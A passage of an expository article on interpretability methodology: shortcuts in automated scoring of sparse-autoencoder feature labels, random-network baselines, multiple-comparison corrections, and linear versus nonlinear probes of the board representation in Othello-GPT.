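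Other tests reveal the answer in different ways. The current version of delphi, a labelling program from the research group EleutherAI, does not centre excerpts by default, but it always marks the same position in excerpts where the feature is inactive. A rule that answers "no" when that position is marked scored 0.978 on items Chen built with the program. In the data that OpenAI released with its 2023 labels, each neuron's five strongest excerpts come first. A rule that predicts activity throughout those five and none elsewhere gets an average simulation score of 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. GPT-4 cannot have used this shortcut, because it never saw the order of the excerpts, but the result shows that a rule can outscore it without using the label or the text.

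The Neuronpedia results also don't show that the scorers used the middle token. If they had, they should have scored close to the shortcut's 0.979. A better test uses the items where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, but Chen found only 16 of these for each of three scorers, among the first 50 features on the site. Eleven were activating excerpts with no mark in the middle, and the scorers correctly accepted nine, nine and ten of them. The other five were silent excerpts with a mark in the middle, and all three scorers correctly rejected every one. This suggests that the scorers were not using the middle token, though 16 items are too few to be sure.

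The number of marks is harder to rule out as a cue, because scorers tended to do better on features where the counting rule also did better (rank correlations of about 0.3). The scorers may have noticed the number of marks, or both they and the counting rule may do well on features that respond sharply to a few words.

The shortcut allows a score higher than 0.838 on these items without any label. A score of 0.838 therefore can't by itself show that the scorer got anything from the label, so it isn't a reliable measure of how much the labels explain. This does not prove that the labels are bad or that the scores rank them incorrectly.

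### Shuffled labels and randomly cut text

Chen's remedy has two parts, which work better together. The first is a shuffled-label control, which gives each feature a different feature's label, keeps the excerpts and the scorer the same, and measures the score again. Any score that remains does not come from how well the label fits the feature. But this control can miss a scorer that combines the label with the shortcut, for example by accepting an excerpt only if the label seems plausible and the middle token has a mark. Shuffling the labels would lower that scorer's score, even though its original score was too high.

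To remove this shortcut, the second part uses 64-token excerpts that Chen cut from ordinary web text, with the feature's peak activity at a random position in each. Most of the 49 features had five such excerpts and five random ones. Predicting activity at the middle token had an average simulation score of 0.732 on the Neuronpedia excerpts, but 0.003 on these. Even the best single position, chosen after seeing the actual activity, scored 0.015.

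| Scorer on the randomly cut text | Correct labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model | 0.194 | 0.019 |

The scores collapse when the labels are shuffled, so the labels carry information about the features, but that information is limited. A correlation of 0.331 corresponds to about 11% of the variation in activation from token to token. Llama's 0.194 is also not clearly better than the 0.171 possible by choosing the best position separately for each feature, although that would require knowing the true activations.

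Jev had scored 0.478 for the same 49 features on the Neuronpedia excerpts. The drop to 0.331 can't be attributed entirely to the shortcut, because the new excerpts were also longer and included more random text. The ranking of the features changed less than their scores, with a rank correlation of 0.732 between the two sets of scores. The old excerpts may therefore still be good enough to identify the better labels, but not to measure how good they are.

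Chen also trained a small network as a scorer on the old excerpts. It scored 0.526 on features it had not seen, compared with 0.438 for the same network trained without any labels. On the randomly cut text, the score of the network trained with labels fell to 0.193.

Fuzzing needs a different repair because its shortcuts are in the marks. Let TV be the total variation distance between the marks on activating and silent excerpts, meaning the largest difference in how often any set of mark patterns occurs in the two groups. Chen shows that a rule based only on marks can have a balanced accuracy of at most

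(1 + TV)/2

If each silent excerpt takes its marks from a randomly chosen activating excerpt, TV is zero and every such rule scores 0.5 on average. Chen worked this out but did not build the test, so nobody yet knows how well scorers would do on it.

### Coffee and coffins

Even with these repairs, most silent excerpts are easy to reject. A stricter test uses the near misses of the previous section as negatives. Suppose a feature responds to protest but is labelled "politics". The scorer accepts all ten activating headlines. Of 20 random silent headlines, it rejects the 19 that are about recipes, football and the like, for a balanced accuracy of (1 + 0.95)/2, or 0.975. If the 20 silent headlines are instead all about budgets and elections, the scorer accepts them all, and its balanced accuracy falls to 0.5. This second test measures whether the label distinguishes protest from the rest of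 politics.

Simulation can also miss that a label is too broad. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that responds to the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". A scorer with a broader label could predict activity on every "stop" and still get a high correlation. The harder negatives for this feature would be sentences such as "the next stop is Vienna".

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) searched by hand for mislabelled SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B. A feature labelled "words related to coffee" responded to "frappuccino" and "arabica" but to none of the other coffee words they tried. Another, labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", did not respond to the word "coffee" by itself but did respond after "cup of" and "drank", even when the drink was poison.

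They also found the opposite mistake, where a feature activates on text that does not fit its label. The feature in the paper's title has the label "references to coffee" but responds to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". Another feature, supposedly about exposure to hazards or influential experiences, responds just as readily to exposure in photography. A feature labelled as about climate change was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

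Features with the same label can behave differently. Three features in different layers were all labelled "references to coffee", but they responded to different parts of the same text about coffee. In a single layer, five features had similar but distinct coffee labels, such as "references to cafés and coffee culture". Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to suit each label and measured how strongly all five features responded. The feature with the matching label responded most strongly in only two of the five cases.

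Steering, which means strengthening or weakening a feature while the model writes, can sometimes catch a bad label. It worked well for a feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms". The model normally completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but it wrote about coffee when the team strengthened the feature. For the "coff" feature, the team used a sentence about five people at a funeral who "lowered the". The model normally wrote "coffin", but it wrote "casket" when the feature was strongly suppressed, which is good evidence that the feature concerns the letters and not the drink. This test worked because the team already suspected a link to coffins. If they had tried only sentences about breakfast, the loss of the word "coffee" would have seemed to confirm that the feature was about the drink.

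Steering can also fail in ways that are hard to interpret. Strengthening a tennis feature a little changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and only strengthening it further produced tennis. Ronge and colleagues picked their examples to show what can go wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often it does.

A feature can be meaningful even if it scores poorly on texts. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that made the model produce words about reputation, though its detection score was only 0.6 because no simple description fit the texts that activated it. They suggest labelling such features by their effect on the output. In their tests, features with low fuzzing scores were on average slightly easier to explain this way.

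### Why use automatic labels at all?

The main reason to automate labelling is scale. Paulo and colleagues estimated that labelling a million features would cost $200, and that scoring 100,000 labels by detection, with 100 excerpts each, would cost $588, about what Oikarinen and colleagues would have paid for three people to rate every image against a single neuron's label. The automatic labels scored about as well as labels written by a human. The scores also agree reasonably well with human judgement. When people rated how well 81 labels fit particular excerpts, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

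There is also good evidence that labels help in detection, where the excerpts have no marks that could reveal the answer. On 50 of the Neuronpedia features, Jev's balanced accuracy was 0.803 with the correct labels and 0.504 with shuffled ones. The silent excerpts were the usual easy kind, so this shows that the labels identify roughly the right subject, not that they are precise.

Automatic scores are easy to repeat, but repeating them does not always give the same result. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, re-scored features of two language models while changing one step of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation,

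ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

where σ²_between is the variance due to lasting differences between features and σ²_within is the variance in the scores of the same feature. An ICC of 1 means that every feature keeps its score, and values near 0 mean that the score says almost nothing about how the feature would do next time.

| Change to the detection test | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
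|---|---|---|
| Rewording the label | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Having another model write the label | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Drawing other excerpts from the same texts | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Detection was the most stable of the scores tested. Fuzzing was unreliable even when only the wording of the label changed, with ICCs of 0.24 and 0.27, although it had agreed well with people in the earlier study. Averages over many features were much more stable. On Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text, including one of computer code. But the ten features with the highest detection scores on one draw of excerpts were hardly more likely than randomly chosen features to be in the top ten on another.

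The average score over hundreds of labels can therefore be reliable even when the score of any one label is not. This matters most when someone searches a large SAE for the best-scoring feature on a subject, because that feature may have scored highest by chance. It takes little work to rescore the few chosen features on several new random samples and to write a handful of harder negative examples for each.

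## Labels from networks that have learned nothing

A label that scores well on every new sample of text may still describe the text and not the network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a good score depends on the network's training. They trained SAEs on language models with random weights, had a language model label the features, and compared the scores with those from trained models. In many cases the scores were about the same.

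### Five versions of each model

The models came from Pythia, a family of open language models, and had between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. The team compared five versions of each model. In the table below, an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token when it enters the model.

| Version | Embeddings | All other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Learned | Random, with the mean and variance of the learned weights |
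| Re-randomised throughout | Random, with the mean and variance of the learned ones | Random, with the mean and variance of the learned weights |
| Step 0 | Random, as they were before training | Random, as they were before training |
| Noise control | New random numbers each time a token occurs | Learned |

In the three randomised versions, the word "vegetables" enters the model as the same list of numbers every time. In the noise control, the model's other weights are fully trained, but the list is different each time, so it can't be used to identify the word.

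The team trained SAEs on 100 million tokens of web text at various layers of each version and picked 100 features at random from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the labels and was also the scorer in fuzzing. The score is the probability that the scorer ranks a correctly marked excerpt above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

For the 6.9-billion-weight model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed close to 0.5. The gap between trained and randomised versions was wider in the smallest models, where the randomised versions scored relatively low, and it narrowed as the models grew.

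The SAEs also reconstructed the internal states of the randomised models about as well as those of the trained one, and much better than those of the noise control. In the larger models, the total activation of the features differed between step 0 and the trained version, probably because training changes the overall size of the weights. The re-randomised versions keep the trained weights' overall size and looked more like the trained model.

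The label score was not very sensitive to the quality of the SAE either. On the one-billion-weight model, the team tried a much smaller SAE that allowed only 4 active features at a time instead of 32. Its labels scored about as well, even though it reproduced the internal states clearly less accurately.

### How random weights pass on words

Any one sentence uses only a few of the words in the language. Suppose a list *z*, mostly zeros, records which words or topics are present, and the model's input is

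*x* = *Dz* + noise

where each column of *D* is the direction for one word or topic. A layer that multiplies its input by random weights *W* produces

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z* + *W* · noise

The layer changes the directions from *D* to *WD* but leaves *z* the same, so an SAE that could have found the few active directions before the layer may well find them after it.

Real layers also include nonlinear steps. Heap and colleagues therefore passed artificial data with sparse structure through small random networks that had such a step, and the structure seemed to survive. They also found signs that random networks create some of this structure themselves. An SAE had much more trouble rewriting pure noise as a few features than it had with the structured data, but the difference was small after a random network had processed both. They leave open which effect matters more in language models. The noise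 control suggests that good label scores, at least, require information about the words to pass through the network.

Many features in the randomised models respond to a single word or piece of a word. One in layer 24 of a randomised model responded to "vegetables", and its label scored 0.960. Another, in layer 28, responded to the ampersand, and its label scored a perfect 1.000. Both labels are correct, but they show only that the network passes on its input.

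Other labels scored well but were incorrect. The label "Polite expressions of gratitude" scored 0.946 for a feature in layer 16, but the feature's five published examples all contain the letters "cou", as in "couple" and the French "découvrir". The reason for the high score is unclear, since nearly all of the feature's activation in the examples used for labelling fell on one token.

### One word or many

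To distinguish features for single words from broader ones, the team measured how widely each feature's activation spread over different tokens. If *p*(*t*) is the share of the total activation that falls on token *t* in the feature's strongest examples, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*(*t*) log *p*(*t*)

A feature that is active only on "vegetables" has an entropy of zero. One that splits its activation equally between "protest" and "march" has an entropy of log 2, and an even split over *n* tokens gives log *n*. The published values seem to be scaled down, because even the noise control's scattered features have entropies of only about 0.5 or 0.6.

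In the trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones. In the randomised models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. Entropy was highest for the noise control, so high entropy alone is not evidence of an abstract concept, and it is more useful to compare entropy with label score. The noise control's features had high entropy and poor labels. In the randomised models, features that covered more tokens tended to have lower-scoring labels. Only the trained model also had features with good labels despite covering many tokens. One of them, in layer 20, responded to parts of surnames such as "Jolie" and "Dunham", with an entropy of 0.639 and a label score of 0.900.

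Entropy can't show whether an individual feature represents more than particular words. EleutherAI's example of a feature that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't" would have an entropy of zero, even though the feature depends on context. Another feature could have higher entropy because it responds to several unrelated words, without representing anything they have in common.

### Objections to the result

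Researchers discussed the first version of the paper in an online thread about the "SAE = dead salmon news". Several accepted the result but blamed it on how the labels were scored. One pointed out that features for single words are the easiest to label, because a scorer can easily predict when they are active. Another offered to bet that features from random networks would be qualitatively much worse.

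The thread also quotes Anthropic's 2023 test of a random one-layer model. Its SAE found many features for single words, such as "file" and "nature". Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable material such as computer code, and Anthropic's researchers could not make much sense of them. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that automatic label scores did distinguish trained from random models in that study.

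One commenter gave a feature that tracks position in a text as an example of something an SAE would not find in a random network. This needs testing, because some language models receive each token's position as part of the input, and random weights might pass that on just as they pass on the word.

Heap and colleagues also cite earlier chess work in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. They suggest that language is a special case because rare words usually express rare ideas, so sparse structure in the input already corresponds to meaning. A useful chess idea such as the knight fork (an attack on two pieces at once) need not be rare in this way.

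The paper's claim is limited to averages. Two sets of 100 features can have the same average score even if 30 features in one set are of a kind that never occurs in the other. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may capture things in trained models that are absent from random ones. They also allow that passing on sparse structure is a simple computation, which an SAE may describe faithfully. But their result means that a high average score is not evidence of learning. To show that a particular feature was learned, researchers have to show that random versions of the same network lack it.

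### Random parts in the SAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained networks (Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3 8B) and randomised part of the SAE. In one variant, they fixed the directions from which the SAE rebuilds the internal state at random values. In a second, they did the same to the weights that determine which inputs activate a feature, apart from a threshold. In a third, the directions started out random and could move, but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting point.

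The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on labels, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. Their scores were also close for picking out known concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and for making targeted changes to the model's answers (0.73 against 0.72). The third variant matched the ordinary SAEs on label scores, but it is not very random, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves 36% of a direction's squared length free to be learned. In the other two variants, the parts of the SAE that were not fixed could still learn from the trained network.

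The team also built artificial data from 3,200 known directions so that they could compare the SAEs' features with those directions. When some directions were much more common than others, all four SAE designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, mainly the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reproduce its input fairly well even when most of its features are wrong.

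### A salmon in a scanner

The thread's title refers to a brain-imaging experiment that Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) reported in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*. They put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. The scanner measures a signal in thousands of small blocks of tissue, called voxels. The team tested whether each voxel's signal differed between when the photographs were shown and periods of rest.

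Of 8,064 voxels, 16 showed a difference at *p* < 0.001, and several of them lay together inside the salmon's brain cavity. At that threshold, a voxel containing only noise has a one in a thousand chance of passing, so about eight should pass by chance. When the team corrected for the number of tests, no voxels remained, even at much more lenient settings.

In a longer version of the paper, Bennett and colleagues describe two kinds of correction. One limits the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests. The other limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. Every major analysis package offered both, but only 193 of 260 relevant studies published in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 had used a correction, and only 9 of 42 researchers at one conference poster session had.

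### Three million comparisons

Matching features to concepts can involve far more statistical tests than analyzing a brain scan. Suppose a researcher compares 10,000 features with 300 concepts and counts a pair as a match if *p* < 0.001. Even if no feature were related to any concept, about 3,000 of the three million pairs would match by chance, an average of ten features per concept. If the tests were independent, about 26% of the features would match at least one concept (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰), and the researcher could give each of them a plausible name.

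Now suppose that 12,000 pairs match. Chance could account for about 3,000 of them, so up to a quarter may be false. In general, if *m* comparisons at a threshold *t* yield *R* matches, the false share is at most about

*m* · *t* / *R*

If the researcher lowers the threshold to 0.0002, chance produces at most about 600 matches. If 9,000 pairs still match, the estimated share of false matches falls below 7%. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the usual way to control the false discovery rate, chooses the most lenient threshold that keeps this estimate below a chosen target. The simplest way to limit the chance of even one false match to 5% is to divide 0.05 by three million, which gives a threshold of about 0.000000017.

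With enough text, even that threshold rules out little more than coincidence. In a million independent examples, a feature with a correlation of only 0.006 with the concept would pass, though the two are almost unrelated. The researcher also has to check how strong the match is and whether a surface pattern would match equally well.

### Synthetic twins

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) controls the false discovery rate by comparing each feature with a synthetic counterpart called a knockoff. The test used 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each marked positive or negative, and an SAE with 32,768 features for the smallest Pythia model. Enkhbayar kept the 512 most active features and generated a knockoff for each without using the positive and negative marks. The knockoffs should correlate with one another and with the other features as the originals do, so that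 swapping a feature with its knockoff leaves the overall statistical pattern unchanged.

A single classifier then predicts the sentiment of each sentence from all 1,024 variables. If *β* is the weight it gives to a feature and *β̃* the weight it gives to the knockoff, the feature's score is

*W* = |*β*| − |*β̃*|

A feature that adds nothing to the prediction is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so its *W* is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with scores of −*t* or lower is therefore an estimate of how many useless features have scores of *t* or higher. The method uses the smallest *t* for which

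(1 + number with *W* ≤ −*t*) / (number with *W* ≥ *t*) ≤ *q*

where *q* is the target false discovery rate. With *q* = 0.1, the threshold came out at 0.158, and 129 of the 512 features passed. For the rule to allow this, at most 11 features can have had scores of −0.158 or lower. About 13 of the 129 could be expected to be false.

That guarantee depends on the knockoffs being good imitations. Enkhbayar generated them as if the activations followed a bell curve, but SAE activations are never negative and are often exactly zero. The test also left out more than 98% of the SAE's features, so it may have missed some that are rarely active but informative. It covered only one layer of one small model.

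Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the features tested carry information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The second claim does not follow, because a feature for actors' names should fail a test for sentiment even if it is real. A feature may also fail because the classifier gives all the weight to another feature that carries nearly the same information. Enkhbayar describes the features with the most negative scores as misleading, but the method relies on useless features getting negative scores by chance.

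### Comparing with a hundred random networks

A correction for multiple tests can remove the salmon's active voxels because they were noise. Features of a random language model often track real patterns in text, so the correction may not remove them. For example, a feature that responds to the word "awful" predicts negative reviews, and will do so in any new sample. It could pass the knockoff test even though the network has learned nothing.

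*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is about this harder problem. The paper uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis finds an explanation in a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. It proposes running the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network. If *B* is the number of copies, then

*p* = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (*B* + 1)

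With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or just under 0.01.

The paper applies this test to probes for sentiment in BERT, using 1,000 sentences from film reviews. The probes did far better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained model from the 100 random ones at any layer, though the trained model's advantage seemed to grow in later layers. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers of the trained model did significantly better than the random models. The other layers may still contain the information, because a word often indicates its own part of speech and even random layers pass the word on. The difference between the trained and random scores measures what training added, and it can be much smaller than the difference between the trained score and guessing.

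The paper's third test used probes that predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Here the random copies of a small Pythia model kept their learned embeddings, which by themselves accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. After the last random layer, this had fallen to about 38%. The trained model's final layers did clearly better, so training had added something beyond the embeddings.

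The choice of null model therefore determines what a comparison can show. Randomising all the weights tests whether training matters at all, while keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the rest tests whether the later layers contribute. The paper also suggests using partly trained models and randomising one block of layers at a time.

Beating random networks is still "a low bar", in the paper's words, because several incompatible explanations may all do it. The paper gives the example of a tiny network that copies its input, 0 or 1, into two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. The network still works when a researcher switches off B, which suggests that only A matters. But it also works when A is switched off, which suggests just as strongly that only B matters. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which rules out the explanation that only B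 matters, and the same experiment on B rules out the explanation that only A does.

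## Black and white, or mine and yours, in an Othello model

Comparing a network with random versions of itself can show that training added something, but not that researchers have named it correctly. Othello-GPT, a small network trained on the board game Othello, is a good case for studying this problem because the list of moves determines the whole board, so anyone can compute exactly what a probe should find.

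Othello is played on an 8-by-8 board that starts with two black and two white discs in the centre. Black moves first. A player must place a disc so that it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between it and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. A single move can flip discs in several directions, and a disc may flip many times in a game.

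Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a language model called Othello-GPT to continue lists of moves. It has eight layers, an internal state of 512 numbers and a vocabulary of 60 words, one for each square that a player can choose. The training data contained no board, no colours and no rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. The error rate was still only 0.02% when the team retrained the model without any games that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible games, so the model had not simply memorised games.

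### Probing for black and white

To find out whether the internal state contains the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which use only weighted sums, did poorly. They were wrong on at least 20.4% of squares at every layer, not much better than the 26.7% that the same kind of probe reached on a network with random weights. The team then tried a probe with two layers,

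softmax(*W*₁ ReLU(*W*₂*x*))

where *x* is the internal state, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax turns the results into probabilities. This nonlinear probe was wrong on only 1.7% of squares at the best layer, but on more than 25% in the random network. The team concluded that the model represents the board in a way that is "nonlinear in an essential way".

A two-layer probe is a small network and can do some computing of its own, so the team also tested whether the model uses the board. They took a position, chose one disc to change to the other colour, and adjusted the internal state in small steps until the probe read the altered board:

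*x*′ = *x* − α ∂*L*/∂*x*

*L* measures how far the probe's reading is from the altered board, and α is the size of the step. The next layer tended to restore the original disc, so they repeated the edit at every later layer. If the model uses this representation to choose its moves, it should now predict legal moves for the altered board.

For a board with *N* legal moves, they took the model's top *N* predictions and counted the illegal moves included plus the legal moves left out. Over 1,000 positions, the edit reduced the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12. Each wrong prediction counts twice, once for the illegal move included and once for the legal move it displaced, so 0.12 is about one wrong move in 17 positions. The edit worked just as well on 1,000 altered boards that cannot arise in legal play, where it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06, and the model can't have memorised the legal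 moves for those boards.

### Neuron 1393

"Black or white" was not the best description of what the model represents, even though the label had passed a held-out test, a comparison with a random network and an intervention.

*Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (Nanda, 2023), a blog post about a weekend's work, describes the clues that revealed this. Nanda distrusted the result because the methods were so powerful, and looked at individual neurons instead. Some were active on every other move, on odd moves in some games and even moves in others. One of them, neuron 1393 in layer 5, seemed to respond on odd moves when D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even moves when the colors were reversed.

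Black normally plays the odd moves, so both conditions mean that D1 belongs to the opponent and E2 to the player about to move. Nanda later found that the neuron also seemed to require C0 to be empty (the post numbers rows from 0). The three squares are adjacent on a diagonal, so a disc played on C0 would trap the one on D1, and the neuron detects that this move is legal, whichever colour is playing.

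Othello-GPT has to predict moves for both players, and the rules treat them alike. If every disc changed colour, black's legal moves would become white's. A neuron that distinguishes "mine" from "yours" can therefore help predict both players' moves, unlike one that distinguishes black from white. People watching a game see black and white, because a disc's colour doesn't depend on whose turn it is. Li and colleagues built this human viewpoint into their probes by choosing the three categories (black, white and empty) before training.

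*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) describes this as the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". The researchers trained linear probes on the same model to classify squares as mine, yours or empty, and the probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly at the best layer. Linear probes for black, white and empty reached 75.0%, and nonlinear probes reached 98.7%.

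Edits also became simpler. Instead of adjusting the state step by step, the team could add a multiple of a single direction *d* at each layer:

*x*′ = *x* + α*d*

Changing a disc's colour this way left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the earlier method. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction left an average of 0.02, compared with 0.11.

### Why the first linear probe had to fail

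Suppose the internal state contains a number *s* that is 1 if the disc on a square is mine and −1 if it is yours, and another number *p* that is 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when *s* and *p* are equal and white when they differ. A linear probe computes *w*₁*s* + *w*₂*p* + *b*, which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two cases of a black disc require

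*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* > 0 and −*w*₁ − *w*₂ + *b* > 0

Adding these gives *b* > 0. The two cases of a white disc give *b* < 0 in the same way, so no choice of weights works. But a two-layer probe can easily compute |*s* + *p*| − 1, which is 1 for every black disc and −1 for every white one.

Nanda suspects that the nonlinear probe took the model's representation of who owned each disc and converted it into colour. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the probe was computing something from simpler linear features. Martin Wattenberg, an author of both Othello papers, had expected the representation to be truly nonlinear.

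The first team's edits could not have revealed the mistake. When black is to move, changing a disc from white to black is the same as changing it from yours to mine, so an edit made at a single move succeeds under either label, as long as the method can find the right change for that move. Distinguishing the labels requires testing the same direction on both players' turns. Nanda trained a linear probe for colour only on positions with black to move, where it was almost perfect. With white to move, it worked fairly well only after its answers for black and white were swapped. A probe trained on white's turns pointed in almost exactly the opposite direction.

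### Floor, ceiling and headroom

An accuracy of 75% for the linear black-and-white probe sounds like partial success. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, offers a way to check such impressions. It places a probe's score between two reference points. The floor is the best score possible from a stated, restricted part of the information in the input, without the model's internal state. The ceiling is the best score possible from the whole input. The gap between them is the headroom, and the share of it that the probe recovers is

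*U* = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If *U* is 0, the probe does no better than the restricted information. If *U* is 1, it does as well as anything could. When the probe predicts a number instead of a category, the score is *R*², the share of the number's variation that the probe accounts for. If *T* is the quantity to predict and *O* is the restricted information, the floor is then

1 − E[Var(*T* | *O*)] / Var(*T*)

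where Var(*T* | *O*) is the variation in *T* that remains once *O* is known, and E is its average. The ceiling has the same formula, with the whole input in place of *O*.

Garg tested the released Othello-GPT on 1,000 new random games. The ceiling is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board. For the floor, Garg gave simple predictors a summary of which player had placed a disc on each square and how long ago, but did not simulate any flips. This is the board as it would look if discs never changed colour. With this information, the predictors were right on 0.80 of squares for black, white and empty. The linear probe was right on 0.74, so

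*U* = (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30

For mine, yours and empty, the floor was 0.81. Linear and nonlinear probes both reached about 0.985, so

*U* = (0.985 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.92

Empty squares are easy to classify, and they inflate the linear probe's score of 0.74. About 46% of squares in these games were empty. If the probe got all of those right, it was right on only about 53% of the discs, since 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.53 ≈ 0.75. That is barely better than guessing the colour at random, which is what we would expect if a linear probe cannot convert ownership into colour.

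*U* can be negative even though the model's input includes everything the floor uses. A linear probe can score below the floor because it can miss information that the internal state contains. Garg therefore also trained linear probes on the internal state and the placement summary together. For black and white, adding the internal state to the summary did not improve accuracy, which was 0.768 without it and 0.767 with it. For mine and yours, adding it raised accuracy from 0.808 to 0.989.

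*U* also depends on how well the probe is trained. Garg's nonlinear probe for black and white reached 0.89, or 45% of the headroom, after training on about 4,700 positions for each square. Li and colleagues trained their probe on more data, and it was right on 98.3% of squares. If the floor was about the same on their positions, that is about 90% of the headroom, and Garg's lower figure mostly reflects the smaller training set.

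In Othello the ceiling never changes, but elsewhere a lower ceiling can reduce the score even when a network's representation is no worse. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of several simulated studies into one estimate, and probed them for a measure of the studies' overall precision. On unfamiliar data the score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so *U* went from 0.78 to 0.82. The new data contained less information about the answer, and the networks extracted about the same share of it.

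Headroom can disappear because the hidden quantity hardly affects the answer or because the input hardly reveals that quantity. In either case, even a very good representation can't do much better than the floor. The first would happen in Othello if flips were very rare, since you could work out almost the whole board from who placed each disc. The second is mostly what happened in the simulated studies.

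### Choosing the floor before seeing the score

Garg computed three floors for Othello, each including the information in the one before. The values of *U* are for linear probes.

| Information in the floor | Floor, black/white | *U*, black/white | Floor, mine/yours | *U*, mine/yours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and position of the square | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Also the last few moves | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
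| Also who placed each disc, and when | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The black-and-white probe recovers a third of the headroom above the first floor and none above the third. Someone who already knew the probe's score of 0.74 could pick the floor that gave the answer they wanted, and could defend either choice. Garg therefore recommends stating the target, the restricted information and the full information before looking at the score. If no single floor is obvious, researchers should report several nested ones, as in the table.

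Beating the first floor shows that the internal state carries information about this particular game, while beating the third shows that it carries some effect of the flips. Li and colleagues made a claim about the actual board, so the third floor is the fairer test. A floor that guessed roughly at flips would be higher and so stricter, but one that simulated them exactly would score 1, and nothing could beat it. Researchers therefore have to decide which methods of guessing are too simple to count as a board.

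The result for mine and yours hardly depends on that decision, which makes it much more convincing. Garg also computed floors for well-known probes of truth, places and users' traits in language models, where the wording of the input can reveal the answer.

### What an edit adds to a probe

A high *U* shows that a probe can recover information from the internal state, but not that the model uses it. The edits show that later layers respond correctly to changes in the board representation. Li and colleagues also changed the squares one at a time to see which ones affected the model's top move. In the model trained on random games, these were almost always the squares that made the move legal.

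Some edits have only a partial effect. Nanda and colleagues found another linear feature that marks which discs the latest move flipped. When they subtracted the "flipped" direction for one of these discs, the average error fell from 1.686 to 0.486. The feature therefore affects the model's predictions, but the model adapted only partly to the altered board, whereas it adapted almost fully when they edited ownership directly.

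A successful edit doesn't show that the model normally gets its answer this way. Nanda and colleagues recorded the layer at which the probes first had all 64 squares right and the layer at which the model's predictions first matched the legal moves exactly. If the model always works out the whole board before choosing a move, the complete board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. But from about move 30, the correct moves often appeared first. This held even when the team required only 90% of the squares to be right, or only the squares that made the moves legal.

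Late in the game, few squares are empty and a larger share of them are legal moves, so simpler cues may be enough to predict those moves. Yet editing the board still reduced the average error from 1.988 to 0.112 on positions after move 30. The model may have two ways to find legal moves, and editing one can change the result even when the other would have been enough. Or, as Nanda and colleagues suggest, early layers may make a rough prediction and later layers may use the board to correct it.

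Othello-GPT also seems to have some redundancy. Nanda and colleagues had to edit several layers to change its predictions reliably, perhaps because unedited information from earlier layers still reached later ones. A failed edit to a single layer would therefore have been weak evidence that the model did not use the board.

### A board or a collection of rules

The probes and edits don't show how the model works out the board. Othello-GPT can't update the board one move at a time, as a programmer would, because it has only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves. It has to work out the effects of many moves at once. Some researchers think it does this with many local rules that each cover a few squares, rather than a general procedure for flipping discs.

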